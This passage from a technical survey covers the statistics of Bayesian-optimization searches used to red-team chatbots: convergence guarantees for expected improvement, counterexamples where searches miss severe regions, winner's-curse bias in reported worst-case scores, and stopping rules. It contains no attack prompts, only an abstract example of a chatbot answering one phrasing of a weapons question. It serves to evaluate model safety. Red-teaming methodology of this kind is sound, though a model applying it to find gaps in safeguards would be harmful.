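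Results on ordinary functions can be far better than the bounds. Wang and colleagues tested their modified rule, which uses one criterion to search and another to report, on a function of four variables for which their bound is of order n^(−1/18). Between about 3,000 and 22,000 queries, that bound falls by only a tenth, while the average shortfall fell from 2.59 to 0.10. However, the function came from the kernel's own space, so the surrogate suited it unusually well.

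Bounds for the squared-exponential kernel still depend on dimension, though they can appear not to. *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (2025) gives one of order n^(−1/2) (log n)^((d+1)/2), where n is the number of queries and d is the number of variables. The power of n is the same for any d, but the exponent of the logarithm grows with d. With 20 variables that exponent is 10.5, and the expression rises until n reaches e²¹, or about 1.3 billion queries.

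### Failure when the scale comes from the scores

All these rates assume that the team fixes the kernel settings in advance. Most teams re-estimate them as scores arrive. As mentioned earlier, Bull proves that EI may then never find the worst input of some smooth functions in the kernel's space.

Bull's bound is too loose to be useful when the prior greatly understates how much severity varies. Its constant contains the factor h(r)/h(−r), where h(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z) and r is the norm B divided by the prior standard deviation τ (with B computed for a kernel of variance 1). The factor is 13 when r is 1, about 7,900 when r is 3, and about 94 million when r is 5.

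The standard estimate of τ² is a weighted sum of squared scores, measured from their estimated mean, divided by n. If severity were a random draw from the prior, this sum would grow in proportion to n and the estimate would converge. But if severity is a function in the kernel's space, the sum never exceeds B². The estimate is then at most B²/n, so r is at least √n, which is 5 after 25 tests. The factor grows exponentially with the number of tests, while the rest of the bound shrinks only as a power of that number.

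Bull also constructs a counterexample, because a large constant in an upper bound doesn't prove that the search fails. It goes as follows, translated to maximization.

1. Severity is 0 over most of the input space and drops smoothly to −1 in one small region. The initial tests very probably miss this region.
2. If later tests enter the region, they return low scores, and the surrogate predicts low severity there. As the estimated scale shrinks, the EI in the region becomes negligible compared with the EI of inputs where severity is 0. After a finite number of tests, the search stops visiting the region's interior.
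3. Some patch inside the region therefore never receives a test. Add a smooth spike there with a peak severity of 1.
4. Every test returns the same score as before, so the search makes the same choices. The incumbent stays at 0 forever, and the shortfall stays at 1.

A comparable chatbot might give mildly rude replies to most prompts and refuse nearly all questions about weapons, but answer one phrasing in full. The search would rate the topic as well defended and never return to it. Bull points out that the function in the counterexample is reasonable to optimize but has probability zero under the Gaussian process model, because it is exactly constant over whole intervals. A chatbot that gives many prompts the same refusal, and so gets the same score on them, would produce such flat stretches.

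One remedy is to leave out the division by n when estimating τ², which keeps the estimate from shrinking to zero. Bull shows that this restores the fixed-prior rates for each function in the kernel's space, provided the search keeps exploring while all scores are equal, for example by testing at random. Another remedy is to estimate the settings from a first batch of tests. Vazquez and Bect note that their convergence result still holds if the team then keeps them fixed.

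Another remedy is to ignore EI with some fixed probability and instead draw the next input uniformly at random from the whole space. Bull proves that this gives nearly the best possible rate for every finite ν, even with the standard estimate of the scale. *Enhancing Gaussian Process Surrogates for Optimization and Posterior Approximation via Random Exploration* (2024) later obtained similar rates for Matérn kernels with other algorithms that explore at random.

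Bull says others have used 0.1 and 0.01 as the probability of a random test. With a budget of 300 queries, a probability of 0.1 gives about 30 random tests. They have a 26 percent chance of reaching a region that makes up 1 percent of the inputs, and a 3 percent chance if the region makes up 0.1 percent. The random tests guarantee eventual success, but with this budget they would probably miss a small region.

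### Kernels that are too smooth

EI can also fail when the kernel is fixed. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (Yarotsky, 2012) studies the squared-exponential kernel with a single variable between −1 and 1. Severity has the same shape as the kernel, a single bump with its peak at 0, and the first test is at the peak. The next four tests are at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23 and −0.1. After that, the tests converge quickly on the peak, and the tenth is less than 10⁻⁴³ from it. Wide gaps remain untested forever, so the search would never find a smooth, higher bump in one of them.

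This happens because functions drawn from a squared-exponential prior are so smooth that their values in any tiny interval determine them everywhere. As tests cluster around the peak, the surrogate's uncertainty therefore vanishes across the whole range, even where nothing has been tested. A function with a bump added in one gap breaks the smoothness assumption, because its values near the peak contain no information about the bump.

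Yarotsky cautions that the example has only one variable and that realistic budgets may be too small for the effect to matter. The calculation also needed 300 digits of precision. Ordinary software avoids this kind of numerical problem by adding a small constant, often called a nugget, to the diagonal of the covariance table K. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* proves that EI with a nugget performs well on average in the long run, but only for functions in the kernel's space, which excludes the added bump. Yarotsky recommends a rougher kernel, such as a Matérn, and notes that adding tests from a fixed sequence that covers the whole search space would also restore convergence.

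### The hidden spike

The counterexamples concern searches that never test certain places, however large the budget, but on a finite budget every search leaves places untested. Suppose a team has run 300 noise-free tests and found a smooth function that fits all the scores. If the team adds a narrow spike that is zero at every tested input, the new function fits the same 300 scores exactly. An adaptive search on the new function would also have chosen the same 300 inputs, because it would have received the same score at every step.

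Any calculation based on these scores gives the same answer for both functions, although their true worst cases can differ by as much as the judge's scale allows. So unless the team has tested every input or assumes something about how quickly severity can change, the only upper limit it can put on the true worst case is the top of the judge's scale, which it knew before running any tests.

If severity belongs to the kernel's space and its norm is at most B, the assumption does produce a limit. With the prior variance set to 1 and no noise, every input satisfies

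f(x) ≤ μ(x) + Bσ(x)

where f(x) is the severity, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation. The highest value of the right-hand side over the pool is a valid upper limit on the worst severity in the pool. But the team has to supply B. The scores show only that B is at least as large as the norm of the smoothest function that fits them. Bull observes that every method of estimating the norm must sometimes do badly, because a function can look as smooth as one likes in the data and still have a spike that nobody has tested.

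In the earlier example, the single test scored 1.0, which implies only that B is at least 1. Three length scales from that test, the prediction is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 1.00, so the limit is 2.01 if the team assumes that B is 2 and 4.01 if it assumes that B is 4. Far from every test, the limit is almost equal to the value of B that the team assumed.

Treating severity as a random draw from the prior replaces the strict limit with a probability. A tall, narrow spike becomes very unlikely instead of impossible. How unlikely depends on the kernel and its length scale, and the scores are not enough to confirm that these are right in untested regions.

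### Cumulative regret and noisy scores

Most theorems about noisy scores bound the cumulative regret rather than bounding the shortfall directly. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all T queries, of the difference in severity between the true worst case and the tested input. A red team cares only about its best result, so its search can succeed even if its cumulative regret is large.

The shortfall of the best tested input is still at most the cumulative regret divided by T, because the smallest of T differences cannot exceed their average. If the cumulative regret grows more slowly than T, this average falls towards zero, and so does the shortfall. Researchers call such a search "no-regret". With noisy scores, however, the team may not know which tested input is best, and the one it names can have a larger shortfall.

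Dividing cumulative regret by T can also give a needlessly weak bound. Cumulative regret never decreases, so dividing it by T cannot prove a rate faster than 1/T, as Bull notes. For Thompson sampling without noise, Wang and Zheng bound the shortfall directly. With one variable and ν = 5/2, their bound shrinks about 100,000-fold when the budget grows a hundredfold, while the older bound, which came from cumulative regret, shrinks about a hundredfold.

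Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze cumulative regret for the three incumbents. They assume that severity is drawn from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, that it changes at a limited rate, and that the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere. Under these assumptions, they show that EI is no-regret if its incumbent is the best posterior mean, either over all inputs or over the tested ones. The regret bounds for these two incumbents differ only by logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, increasing the budget a hundredfold shrinks the bound on average regret by a factor of 2.3 with 2 variables and 1.26 with 20.

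The only guarantee for the best observation is that either the search is no-regret or there is a fast-shrinking bound on what Wang and colleagues call the noisy simple regret. Translated to maximization, this regret is the true worst case minus the highest score received so far. It differs from the shortfall because the highest score includes luck. If an input with a severity of 0.5 receives a lucky score of 1.0 and the true worst case is 0.9, the noisy simple regret is -0.1, while the input's shortfall is 0.4.

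Such luck is common. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, on a four-variable function with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the best score had typically passed the true optimum within the 40 initial tests. They also explain why the search may not recover. The highest score never comes down, so once it exceeds the true worst case, no input's true score can beat it. As uncertainty shrinks, the search increasingly chooses inputs for their uncertainty alone and may stop concentrating on the worst regions.

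Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, also use the highest score in what they describe as the first convergence rates for EI with noisy observations. Someone who reads these results as bounds on the shortfall could conclude that a red team has nearly found the worst input when it has only had a lucky score.

### A few hundred queries on text

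Asymptotic results can't be used to calculate the shortfall after 300 queries, because they describe what happens as the budget grows without limit, and their constants depend on quantities the team doesn't know, such as the norm of the severity function. Some of the bounds are still rising at 300 queries. For a squared-exponential kernel and the best posterior mean over all inputs, the 2025 bound on average regret is of order T^(−1/4) (log T)^((d+2)/2). If constants are ignored, this bound rises until about 3,000 queries with 2 variables and about 10¹⁹ with 20.

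The assumptions behind the bounds also fit text poorly. Two prompts with almost the same embedding can have very different severities, as in the misspelled-keyword example earlier. A function in the kernel's space can change that sharply only if its norm is enormous, which makes the constants in the bounds enormous too. The number of variables may matter less than the rates imply, because severity could depend on just a few directions in the embedding. A kernel that captured those directions could make learning much faster, but they are hard to identify from a few hundred scores.

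The rate may also be the wrong measure on a small budget. Bull suggests that the time a search needs to find the region around the optimum may matter more than how quickly it improves once there. With 300 queries, a red team could come close to the worst prompt in a moderately bad region and never test the region that contains the worst failure.

The negative results are easier to apply, because they identify settings that can make a search fail however many queries it runs. A team can use a Matérn kernel and stop the estimated scale from shrinking towards zero, neither of which takes extra queries. It can also reserve some queries for random tests and, when scores are noisy, use a posterior mean as the incumbent.

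## What is proved about bias in the reported maximum

Some theorems, mostly from statistics and economics, address whether the score that the team reports for the input its search finds is too high or too low on average. Convergence theorems concern the input itself.

### When the team scores every candidate

Suppose a team scores every input in its pool and reports the highest score. Each score is unbiased, which means that its average over repeated campaigns equals the input's severity. The highest score is nevertheless too high on average. In any one campaign, it is at least as high as the score of the input that is truly worst. Its average is therefore at least as high as the average score of that input, which is the worst severity in the pool. With Yᵢ for the score of input i and sᵢ for its severity,

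E[max Yᵢ] ≥ max E[Yᵢ] = max sᵢ

Because the maximum is a convex function, Jensen's inequality implies that the highest noisy score is, on average, at least as high as the worst input's expected score. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the two are equal only if the worst input gets the highest score every time. Otherwise, the reported maximum is too high on average.

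The excess can be large. Suppose 200 prompts each draw a harmful output in 10 percent of runs, and the team runs each prompt 10 times. The chance that any one prompt produces 4 or more harmful outputs is 1.28 percent. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 1 − 0.9872²⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. The team would report a prompt with a failure rate of 40 percent or more, although every prompt's true rate is 10 percent. Over many such campaigns, the highest observed rate averages 42 percent.

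This is the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. In their example, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 alternatives, it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

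The bias shrinks when the alternatives' true values differ, because luck then has less influence on which one gets the highest estimate. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen alternative's estimate exceeds its own true value by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations, the excess is 0.21. The 2006 paper gave much smaller figures, 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation. Those original figures are close to the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best alternative. That excess is smaller because the chosen alternative is sometimes not the best one. For a red team, the larger excess is the selection bias, and the smaller one is the error relative to the true value of the worst input in the pool.

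No formula can remove the second error in every case. Van Hasselt cites proofs that no estimator of the highest severity is unbiased for every possible set of severities, even with only two inputs and normal noise. The higher of two severities has a kink where they are equal, but the average of any estimator changes smoothly as the severities change, so that average cannot equal the higher severity everywhere.

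### When most candidates are untested

Jensen's inequality compares the highest score with the worst severity among the inputs the team scored. Suppose the pool contains 20,000 prompts. One draws a harmful output in 90 percent of runs, and each of the others in 10 percent. The team has 2,000 queries and picks its prompts at random.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts tested | Average highest rate if the team misses the severe prompt | Chance of testing the severe prompt |
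|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.42 | 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.1% |

With 10 runs per prompt, the team will almost certainly miss the severe prompt and report a rate of about 0.42. That is four times the true rate of the prompt it names, but less than half the 0.90 rate of the severe prompt, which is the worst in the pool. If the severe prompt's rate were 0.30, the same report would be 0.12 too high. The report overstates the worst rate when luck raises the named prompt's score by more than the gap between that prompt's true rate and the worst prompt's, and understates it when luck adds less.

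Repeat runs reduce the effect of luck on a prompt's score but leave fewer queries for new prompts. Running each prompt once gives the best chance of testing the severe prompt, but about 200 of the 2,000 prompts will produce a harmful output and get a perfect score. The team can't tell which of them, if any, is the severe prompt.

### Four numbers a team could report

A team with a surrogate has more choices than the highest score. It could report any of these:

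- The highest observed score.
- The posterior mean at the chosen input, which is the surrogate's prediction μ for the input that the team names.
- A retest, which is the average score over fresh runs of the chosen input.
- The posterior expected maximum, which is the surrogate's average for the highest severity anywhere in the pool.

The posterior mean at the chosen input has no selection bias if the prior is correct. A correct prior means that the severities really are a random draw from the surrogate's prior and that the noise has the assumed distribution. Let D stand for all the results and x̂ for the input that the team picks after seeing them. For every input x, the prediction μ(x) is the average of f(x) given D. Given D, the team's choice x̂ is a particular input, so

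E[f(x̂) | D] = μ(x̂), and averaging over D gives E[μ(x̂) − f(x̂)] = 0

The proof works for any rule that picks x̂ from the results, including picking the highest prediction. It also works when the team chose its tests adaptively, because the posterior takes every score into account. However, the average is over many tested models whose severities follow the prior, so the prediction for any one model can still be too high or too low.

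The posterior expected maximum is at least as large as the highest posterior mean. The highest severity in the pool is at least f(x) for every input x, so its average given D is at least μ(x) for every x, including the one with the highest μ. If the team names x̂, the difference is

E[max f | D] − μ(x̂) = E[max f − f(x̂) | D]

The right-hand side is the expected shortfall within the pool. If a team's prior is correct, reporting both numbers therefore also reports how much the team expects to have missed.

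A retest needs no prior. The noise in the fresh runs is independent of the noise that led the team to choose the input, so the average of those runs is an unbiased estimate of the input's severity for every tested model. A retest removes the selection bias but does not reduce the shortfall, because it does not try any new input. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) make the same point about decisions in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, where correcting the estimated benefit of an ineffective policy does not help anyone find a more effective one.

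To compare the four numbers, suppose a pool contains 1,000 inputs whose severities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each test is a single run with noise variance 1, and the surrogate's prior is correct. The posterior mean of a tested input is then half its score. The team names the input with the highest score. The table gives averages over many such pools.

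| Inputs tested | Highest observed score | Posterior mean at the chosen input | Retest | Posterior expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The worst severity in the pool averages 3.24. The highest score is about 1.1 below that after 10 tests, 0.3 above it after 100 and 1.3 above it after 1,000. It is closest after 100 tests only because two large errors nearly cancel. The score overstates its input's true severity by 1.77 (the selection bias), and that severity is 1.47 below the worst in the pool (the shortfall). The shortfall is still 0.95 after 1,000 tests, because noise often gives a milder input the highest score.

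In the first two rows, the retest is further from the worst case than the highest score is, which is the trade-off described earlier. Van Hasselt proves a similar result for estimates that use one part of the data to choose a candidate and another to evaluate it. On average, these estimates never exceed the highest severity, and they fall below it whenever the chosen candidate might be a milder one. In some cases this underestimate is larger than the overestimate they were meant to avoid, even though the team has scored every candidate.

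The posterior expected maximum is the only one of the four that is right on average about the worst input in the pool. This is consistent with the proofs that van Hasselt cites, which rule out an estimator that is unbiased for every set of severities, because this one is unbiased only on average over the prior. Teams usually have to compute it by simulation, and it depends heavily on the prior. After 10 tests, 990 of the 1,000 inputs are untested, and its estimate of 3.24 comes almost entirely from the assumption that their severities follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1.

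### When the model is wrong

The Bayesian solution is "rather straightforward", as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes it, only for someone who knows the right prior and noise. If the team in the example assumes a noise variance of 0.25 when it is 1, the surrogate multiplies each score by 0.8 instead of 0.5. After 100 tests, the average posterior mean at the chosen input is 2.84 while its average severity is 1.77, so more than half of the original selection bias remains.

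The wrong prior can also cause an optimistic error. If most inputs are harmless and a few are extremely severe, a normal prior with a variance of 1 shrinks the severe inputs' scores too far toward the prior mean. An input with a severity of 4 that also scores 4 would get a posterior mean of 2.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) examines this problem in estimating the value of whichever option looks best. Applied economists often use a normal prior that they estimate from the data. The paper notes that this removes the winner's curse if the prior matches the distribution of true effects, but not in general. It tests the normal prior in simulations of picking the neighbourhoods with the best economic prospects for children, based on data from the 50 largest US commuting zones. The prior reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

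A surrogate with the wrong shape can bring the bias back even without noise, as in the earlier example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. As a variable t goes from 0 to 1, the true outcome rises linearly from 0 to its peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0. The analyst has unlimited noise-free data, spread evenly over the range, and fits a straight line through the origin. Because the fitted line always rises, the analyst chooses t = 1, where the line predicts (1 + t₀)/2 times the peak but the true outcome is 0.

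If t₀ is 0.95, the model predicts 97.5 percent of the peak at t = 1, where the true outcome is zero. The model still looks accurate, with a mean squared error of less than 2 percent of the squared peak, because it is badly wrong only in the last twentieth of the range, which is the part the optimizer selects.

Sample splitting does not help here. The analyst could choose t with a model fitted to half of the data and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other half, but both halves give the same line, so the second model has the same error as the first. Splitting protects against random noise that differs between the halves, but this error comes from the shape of the model.

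The paper's second construction uses a model of the correct form. The data come from people who nearly all received the same treatment, and the outcome depends on a personal characteristic but not on the treatment. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, cannot separate the characteristic's overall effect from an effect it has only under the common treatment, so it splits the effect evenly between the two. The fitted model then predicts a gain from matching treatments to people, though none is possible. A model fitted to separate data makes nearly the same mistake. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a form of ridge regression, so a red team's surrogate can make the same kind of error in regions with few tests.

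The paper also simulates a more realistic case, assigning refugees to 43 locations, in which no assignment could improve on a random one. Evaluating assignments with predictive models still gave estimated employment gains of around 60 percent.

The retest that still works is to run the chosen input again on the tested model and average the judge's scores for the new outputs. It uses measured outcomes instead of predictions, so errors in the surrogate cannot affect it. In the first construction, a single measurement at t = 1 would return zero and show that the prediction was false. A red team can rerun a prompt, but someone assigning refugees can't observe how the same person would have done in another city, which is why analysts turn to models there.

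Two shortcuts would bring back some of the selection bias. In the 200-prompt example, fresh runs of the chosen prompt would show a 10 percent failure rate on average. If the team combined 10 fresh runs with the original 10, the average would be 26 percent, because the original runs, chosen for their high score, would still be half the data. If it retested 20 of the prompts 10 times each and reported the highest result, it would report about 30 percent on average. It is better to pick one prompt before retesting and report its retest whatever the result. For a prompt with a 10 percent failure rate, 100 fresh runs give a standard error of 3 percentage points and take a twentieth of the 2,000 queries used in the search.

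### How adaptive choice changes the bias

In an adaptive search, luck affects which inputs the team tests next, as well as which input it reports. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the effect on later tests can make the average score of every option too low.

The simplest case has two prompts, A and B, and three runs. Suppose each prompt produces a harmful output half the time. The team runs each prompt once and gives the third run to the prompt with the higher score, or to A if they tie. The table shows what happens after each of the four equally likely pairs of first results, averaged over the outcome of the third run.

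| First results (A, B) | Third run | Average for A | Average for B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | A | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0 | A | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | A | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Each prompt's average is about 0.06 below its severity of 0.50. When a prompt's first score is high by chance, the team runs it again, and the second score tends to bring its average down. When the first score is low by chance, the team often drops the prompt, so its average stays low. The higher of the two averages is still 0.19 too high, because the team picks it after seeing the results.

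Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for the bias in one option's average:

bias = −Cov(average, number of runs) / E[number of runs]

In the example, the covariance for prompt A is 0.109 and its expected number of runs is 1.75, which gives a bias of −0.0625. The bias is negative whenever options with higher averages get more runs.

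Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because the result applies to an option and a time that the analyst fixes in advance. Choosing which option to report after seeing the scores pushes the bias upwards, as does stopping when a score is high enough. For example, if a tester reruns a prompt until its first harmful output and then reports one failure in that many runs, the reported rate for a prompt with a true rate of 10 percent averages about 26 percent. Nie and colleagues themselves point out that the average of whichever option looks best is likely to be too high.

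When a search combines all three kinds of adaptivity, the total bias can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues prove that it is positive for lil'UCB, a standard algorithm for finding the best of several options, but leave open whether it is also positive for other algorithms for that task.

These results do not transfer directly to a search with a Gaussian process. Nie and colleagues' proof for three or more options assumes that when the team does not pick an option, that option's scores do not affect which other option it picks. A Gaussian process breaks this assumption because a score on one prompt changes the predictions for similar prompts. Many searches also never rerun an input, so each tested input has a single score, which is unbiased because the team chose the input before seeing the score. An unluckily low score can still lower the predictions for neighbouring inputs, so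 that the search never tests them.

The selection bias can even be negative when earlier scores affect which prompts the search tries next. Suppose prompt A scores 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, so its severity is 0.5. A similar prompt, B, always scores 0.9, and prompts elsewhere score 0. The search tests A first. If A scores 0.7, the search tries similar prompts and finds B, and the team correctly reports 0.9. If A scores 0.3, the search spends the rest of a small budget elsewhere, and the team reports 0.3 for A. On average, the reported score is 0.1 below the severity of the input the team names and 0.3 below the true worst case. The argument from Jensen's inequality does not rule this out because it assumes that the set of scored inputs does not depend on luck.

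The posterior mean at the chosen input remains unbiased in all these cases if the prior is correct, and retesting that input gives an unbiased estimate under any prior.

### Corrections without a retest

Statisticians have developed corrections that use only the original scores. These can be applied when nobody can rerun the chosen input, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model.

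Andrews and colleagues correct the winning score for having had to beat the runner-up. Suppose two inputs' scores have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the winner scores 3.0. If the runner-up scored 2.0, the winner could have won only with a score above 2.0. The correction finds the true severity for which half of such winning scores would be below 3.0, which is about 2.7. The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever input wins.

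The correction becomes extreme when the top two scores are close. If the runner-up had scored 2.9, the estimate would fall to about −3.8. A narrow win is weak evidence of the winner's severity because a mild input that barely passed the threshold would produce the same pattern. Confidence intervals from this method can have infinite expected length.

Another method, projection, widens the ordinary interval enough to cover all candidates' severities at once. With 200 independent candidates, a 95 percent interval extends 3.7 standard deviations on each side of the score instead of 1.96. The projection interval is valid on average over the inputs that might have won, but not for each possible winner separately. Andrews and colleagues combine the two methods in a hybrid that limits the interval's width after a close result. In their simulations with 10 and 50 candidates, the hybrid interval had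 a shorter median length than the projection interval in every case.

The best correction also depends on how much the candidates differ. In simulations of experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the treatments' effects differed greatly. When the effects were the same, the best method was cross-fitting, which repeatedly uses one part of the data to choose a treatment and the rest to evaluate it. A red team would have to choose a correction without knowing how much its worst inputs differ.

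All these methods start from a fixed list of scored candidates, so they do not account for an adaptive search that chose which inputs to score. Nie and colleagues use a likelihood that accounts for every choice made during the search. In their short experiments, it left between 2 and 18 percent of the original bias. But the analyst must know the exact selection rule, and the team must add random noise to the choices during the search, so nobody can apply the method to a campaign that is already over.

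Nie and colleagues compared it with a simpler approach that takes two samples at every step, one to guide the search and one to estimate the averages. This removes the bias but leaves half as many steps for the search. In their experiments with up to 40 samples, the simpler approach had a mean squared error 1 to 35 percent higher than that of the uncorrected averages.

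## Experiments in which the true maximum is known

No theorem gives the shortfall after a few hundred queries, but researchers can measure it when they already know the true maximum. Some use mathematical functions whose maximum they can compute. Others score every candidate in a pool in advance, then run a search that receives scores only for the candidates it selects. These experiments can also test whether a search estimates its shortfall correctly, which a team would need to know before stopping early.

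### Simulating the maximum from the surrogate

*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) proposes a stopping rule based on this estimate. The team chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ. After each test, the search stops if, according to the surrogate, the best input found has a shortfall of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

1. Take as the candidate the input with the highest posterior mean.
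2. Draw a complete function at random from the surrogate's distribution. It gives every input a severity, in a way that is consistent with the scores so far.
3. Find the function's highest value and subtract its value at the candidate. The difference is the candidate's shortfall if this function is the true one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compute the share of draws in which the difference is at most ε.
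5. If the share is clearly above the required probability, stop and report the candidate. If it is clearly below, run another test. If it is too close to call, draw more functions.

The draws take computing time but no queries. Wilson starts with 64 draws and increases the total by half in each round until a confidence interval for the share excludes the threshold. Half of δ covers the risk that the candidate is not good enough, and the other half covers errors in the simulation. In the experiments, Wilson capped the draws at 1,000 per decision.

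Both values in step 3 must come from the same draw. Suppose the candidate is almost certainly the worst input, but its severity could be from 0.6 to 1.0. In almost every draw the candidate is the maximum, so the difference is zero. Comparing the maximum from one draw with the candidate's value from another would produce gaps of up to 0.4, and the search might never stop. Another stopping rule compares the highest upper confidence limit with the highest lower confidence limit. In Wilson's noisiest tests, searches using that rule typically ran until the query limit, probably for a similar reason.

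The rule is easy to compute by hand for the earlier pool of 1,000 inputs with independent, standard normal severities. Suppose a team has run 100 noise-free tests and its highest score is b. The probability that none of the other 900 inputs exceeds b by more than 0.1 is Φ(b + 0.1)⁹⁰⁰. The highest of 100 scores averages 2.51, which gives a probability of about 2 percent, so the search continues. If the team had happened to find an input with a severity of 3.8, the probability would be 96 percent and the search could stop. But if a few inputs in the pool were far more severe than the assumed distribution allows, the team would stop too early.

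Wilson proves that, under mild conditions, the search eventually stops and returns an input whose value is within ε of the maximum with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds only if the surrogate is correct.

### How often the rule was right

Wilson ran 100 searches on nearly every problem, up to a generous query limit, and then worked out where the rule would have stopped each one. The searches used an acquisition function related to EI that measures improvement in posterior means. The target was a 95 percent chance of being within ε of the optimum, with ε set to 0.1 for the test functions and 1 percentage point of error for the XGBoost classifier. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 (low) or 0.1 (high).

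| Problem | Query limit | Median queries to get within ε | Median queries at stopping | Runs that ended within ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, true kernel, low noise | 64 | 10 | 17 | 97% |
| 4 variables, true kernel, low noise | 128 | 27 | 64 | 99% |
| 4 variables, true kernel, high noise | 256 | 30 | 86 | 96% |
| 6 variables, true kernel, high noise | 512 | 65 | 235 | 100% |
| 4 variables, fitted kernel, low noise | 128 | 35 | 61 | 88% |
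| 4 variables, fitted kernel, high noise | 256 | 51 | 100 | 92% |
| Hartmann function, 6 variables | 64 | 36 | 40 | 64% |
| Tuning an XGBoost classifier, 3 variables | 128 | 4 | 28 | 99% |

On every problem, at least half of the runs stopped before reaching the limit. The success rates also include the runs that reached it.

In the first four rows, the test functions were random draws from the surrogate's own prior, and the rule met its target each time. Most of the queries came after the search had found a good enough input. With six variables and high noise, the median search got within ε after 65 queries but needed another 170 to confirm it. The smallest fixed budget that would have achieved 95 percent success on that problem was 227 queries, close to the rule's 235, but a team could have identified it only in hindsight. Searches stopped sooner when the maximum was far above the function's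 typical values, as in the pool example.

When the surrogate estimated its kernel settings from the scores, the success rate on four-variable functions fell below the target. In some of these runs, the surrogate underestimated how much the function varied and the search stopped too early. On the six-variable Hartmann function, a third of the searches overestimated the function's smoothness and settled on a local optimum 0.12 short of the global optimum. These runs would have counted as successes with a slightly larger ε. But in a red-team campaign, such a search would report 95 percent confidence in a result outside its tolerance.

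Wilson found it easy to construct other cases in which a badly fitted surrogate led to bad stopping decisions. He recommends priors that favour short length scales and large variances, which keep the surrogate's uncertainty higher in untested regions.

Wilson also tested the older rule of stopping when the acquisition function becomes small. Wilson had to set the cutoff at ε/32,768 to make this rule reliable on functions drawn from the prior. Looking only one test ahead is therefore a serious limitation for a stopping rule, even when the surrogate is correct.

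*Local Entropy Search over Descent Sequences for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adapts Wilson's rule to a weaker claim, that the candidate is within ε of the best value a local search could reach from its starting point. A red team could satisfy this rule in a mildly bad region without testing the worst one.

### Stopping rules based on upper confidence bounds

Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, replace the simulation with a formula. It applies to searches that test the input with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + cσ. If every severity lies between μ − cσ and μ + cσ, the true worst case is no higher than the chosen input's upper bound, because no other input has a higher one. The chosen input's severity is at least its lower bound, so it falls short of the true worst case by at most 2cσ, the width of that input's interval.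 In a continuous space, the formula also needs a small extra term.

Wang and colleagues tighten this bound, mainly by using a smaller multiplier for the lower limit. In the four-variable cases they tabulate, the new bound is 30 to 33 percent lower. The search stops when the bound falls to ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every step, so the severity of the last input chosen is within ε of the maximum. The guarantee assumes that severity is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and that the noise is normal. The formula also requires the search to choose the input with the highest upper limit, so it does not apply to EI.

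The bound still requires a very precise estimate. In one of their cases, with four variables and 20 queries, the two multipliers are about 10.2 and 3.7. To certify a shortfall of at most 0.1 prior standard deviations, σ at the chosen input must fall below 0.7 percent of the prior standard deviation. If the noise in each score were half the prior standard deviation, a single input would have to be run about 5,000 times to reach that precision.

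Wang and colleagues compared their criterion with Wilson's rule over 50 runs per problem, with upper-confidence-bound searches for both. The table shows the mean stopping iteration for six-variable functions, with the share of runs within ε in brackets. The limit was 512 iterations and the target was again 95 percent.

| Surrogate and noise | Criterion of Wang and colleagues | Wilson's rule |
|---|---|---|
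| True kernel, lower noise | 483 (100%) | 14 (96%) |
| True kernel, higher noise | 510 (100%) | 16 (92%) |
| Fitted kernel, lower noise | 124 (72%) | 8 (20%) |
| Fitted kernel, higher noise | 80 (60%) | 8 (18%) |

With the true kernel, the new criterion was always right but saved almost no queries. With a fitted kernel, which a red team would have to use, neither rule came close to 95 percent. Searches that ran to the limit got within ε every time, so early stopping caused all the failures in the last two rows. The new criterion also missed its target in tests on tuning two machine-learning classifiers, where it succeeded 78 and 76 percent of the time, compared with 62 and 60 percent for Wilson's rule.

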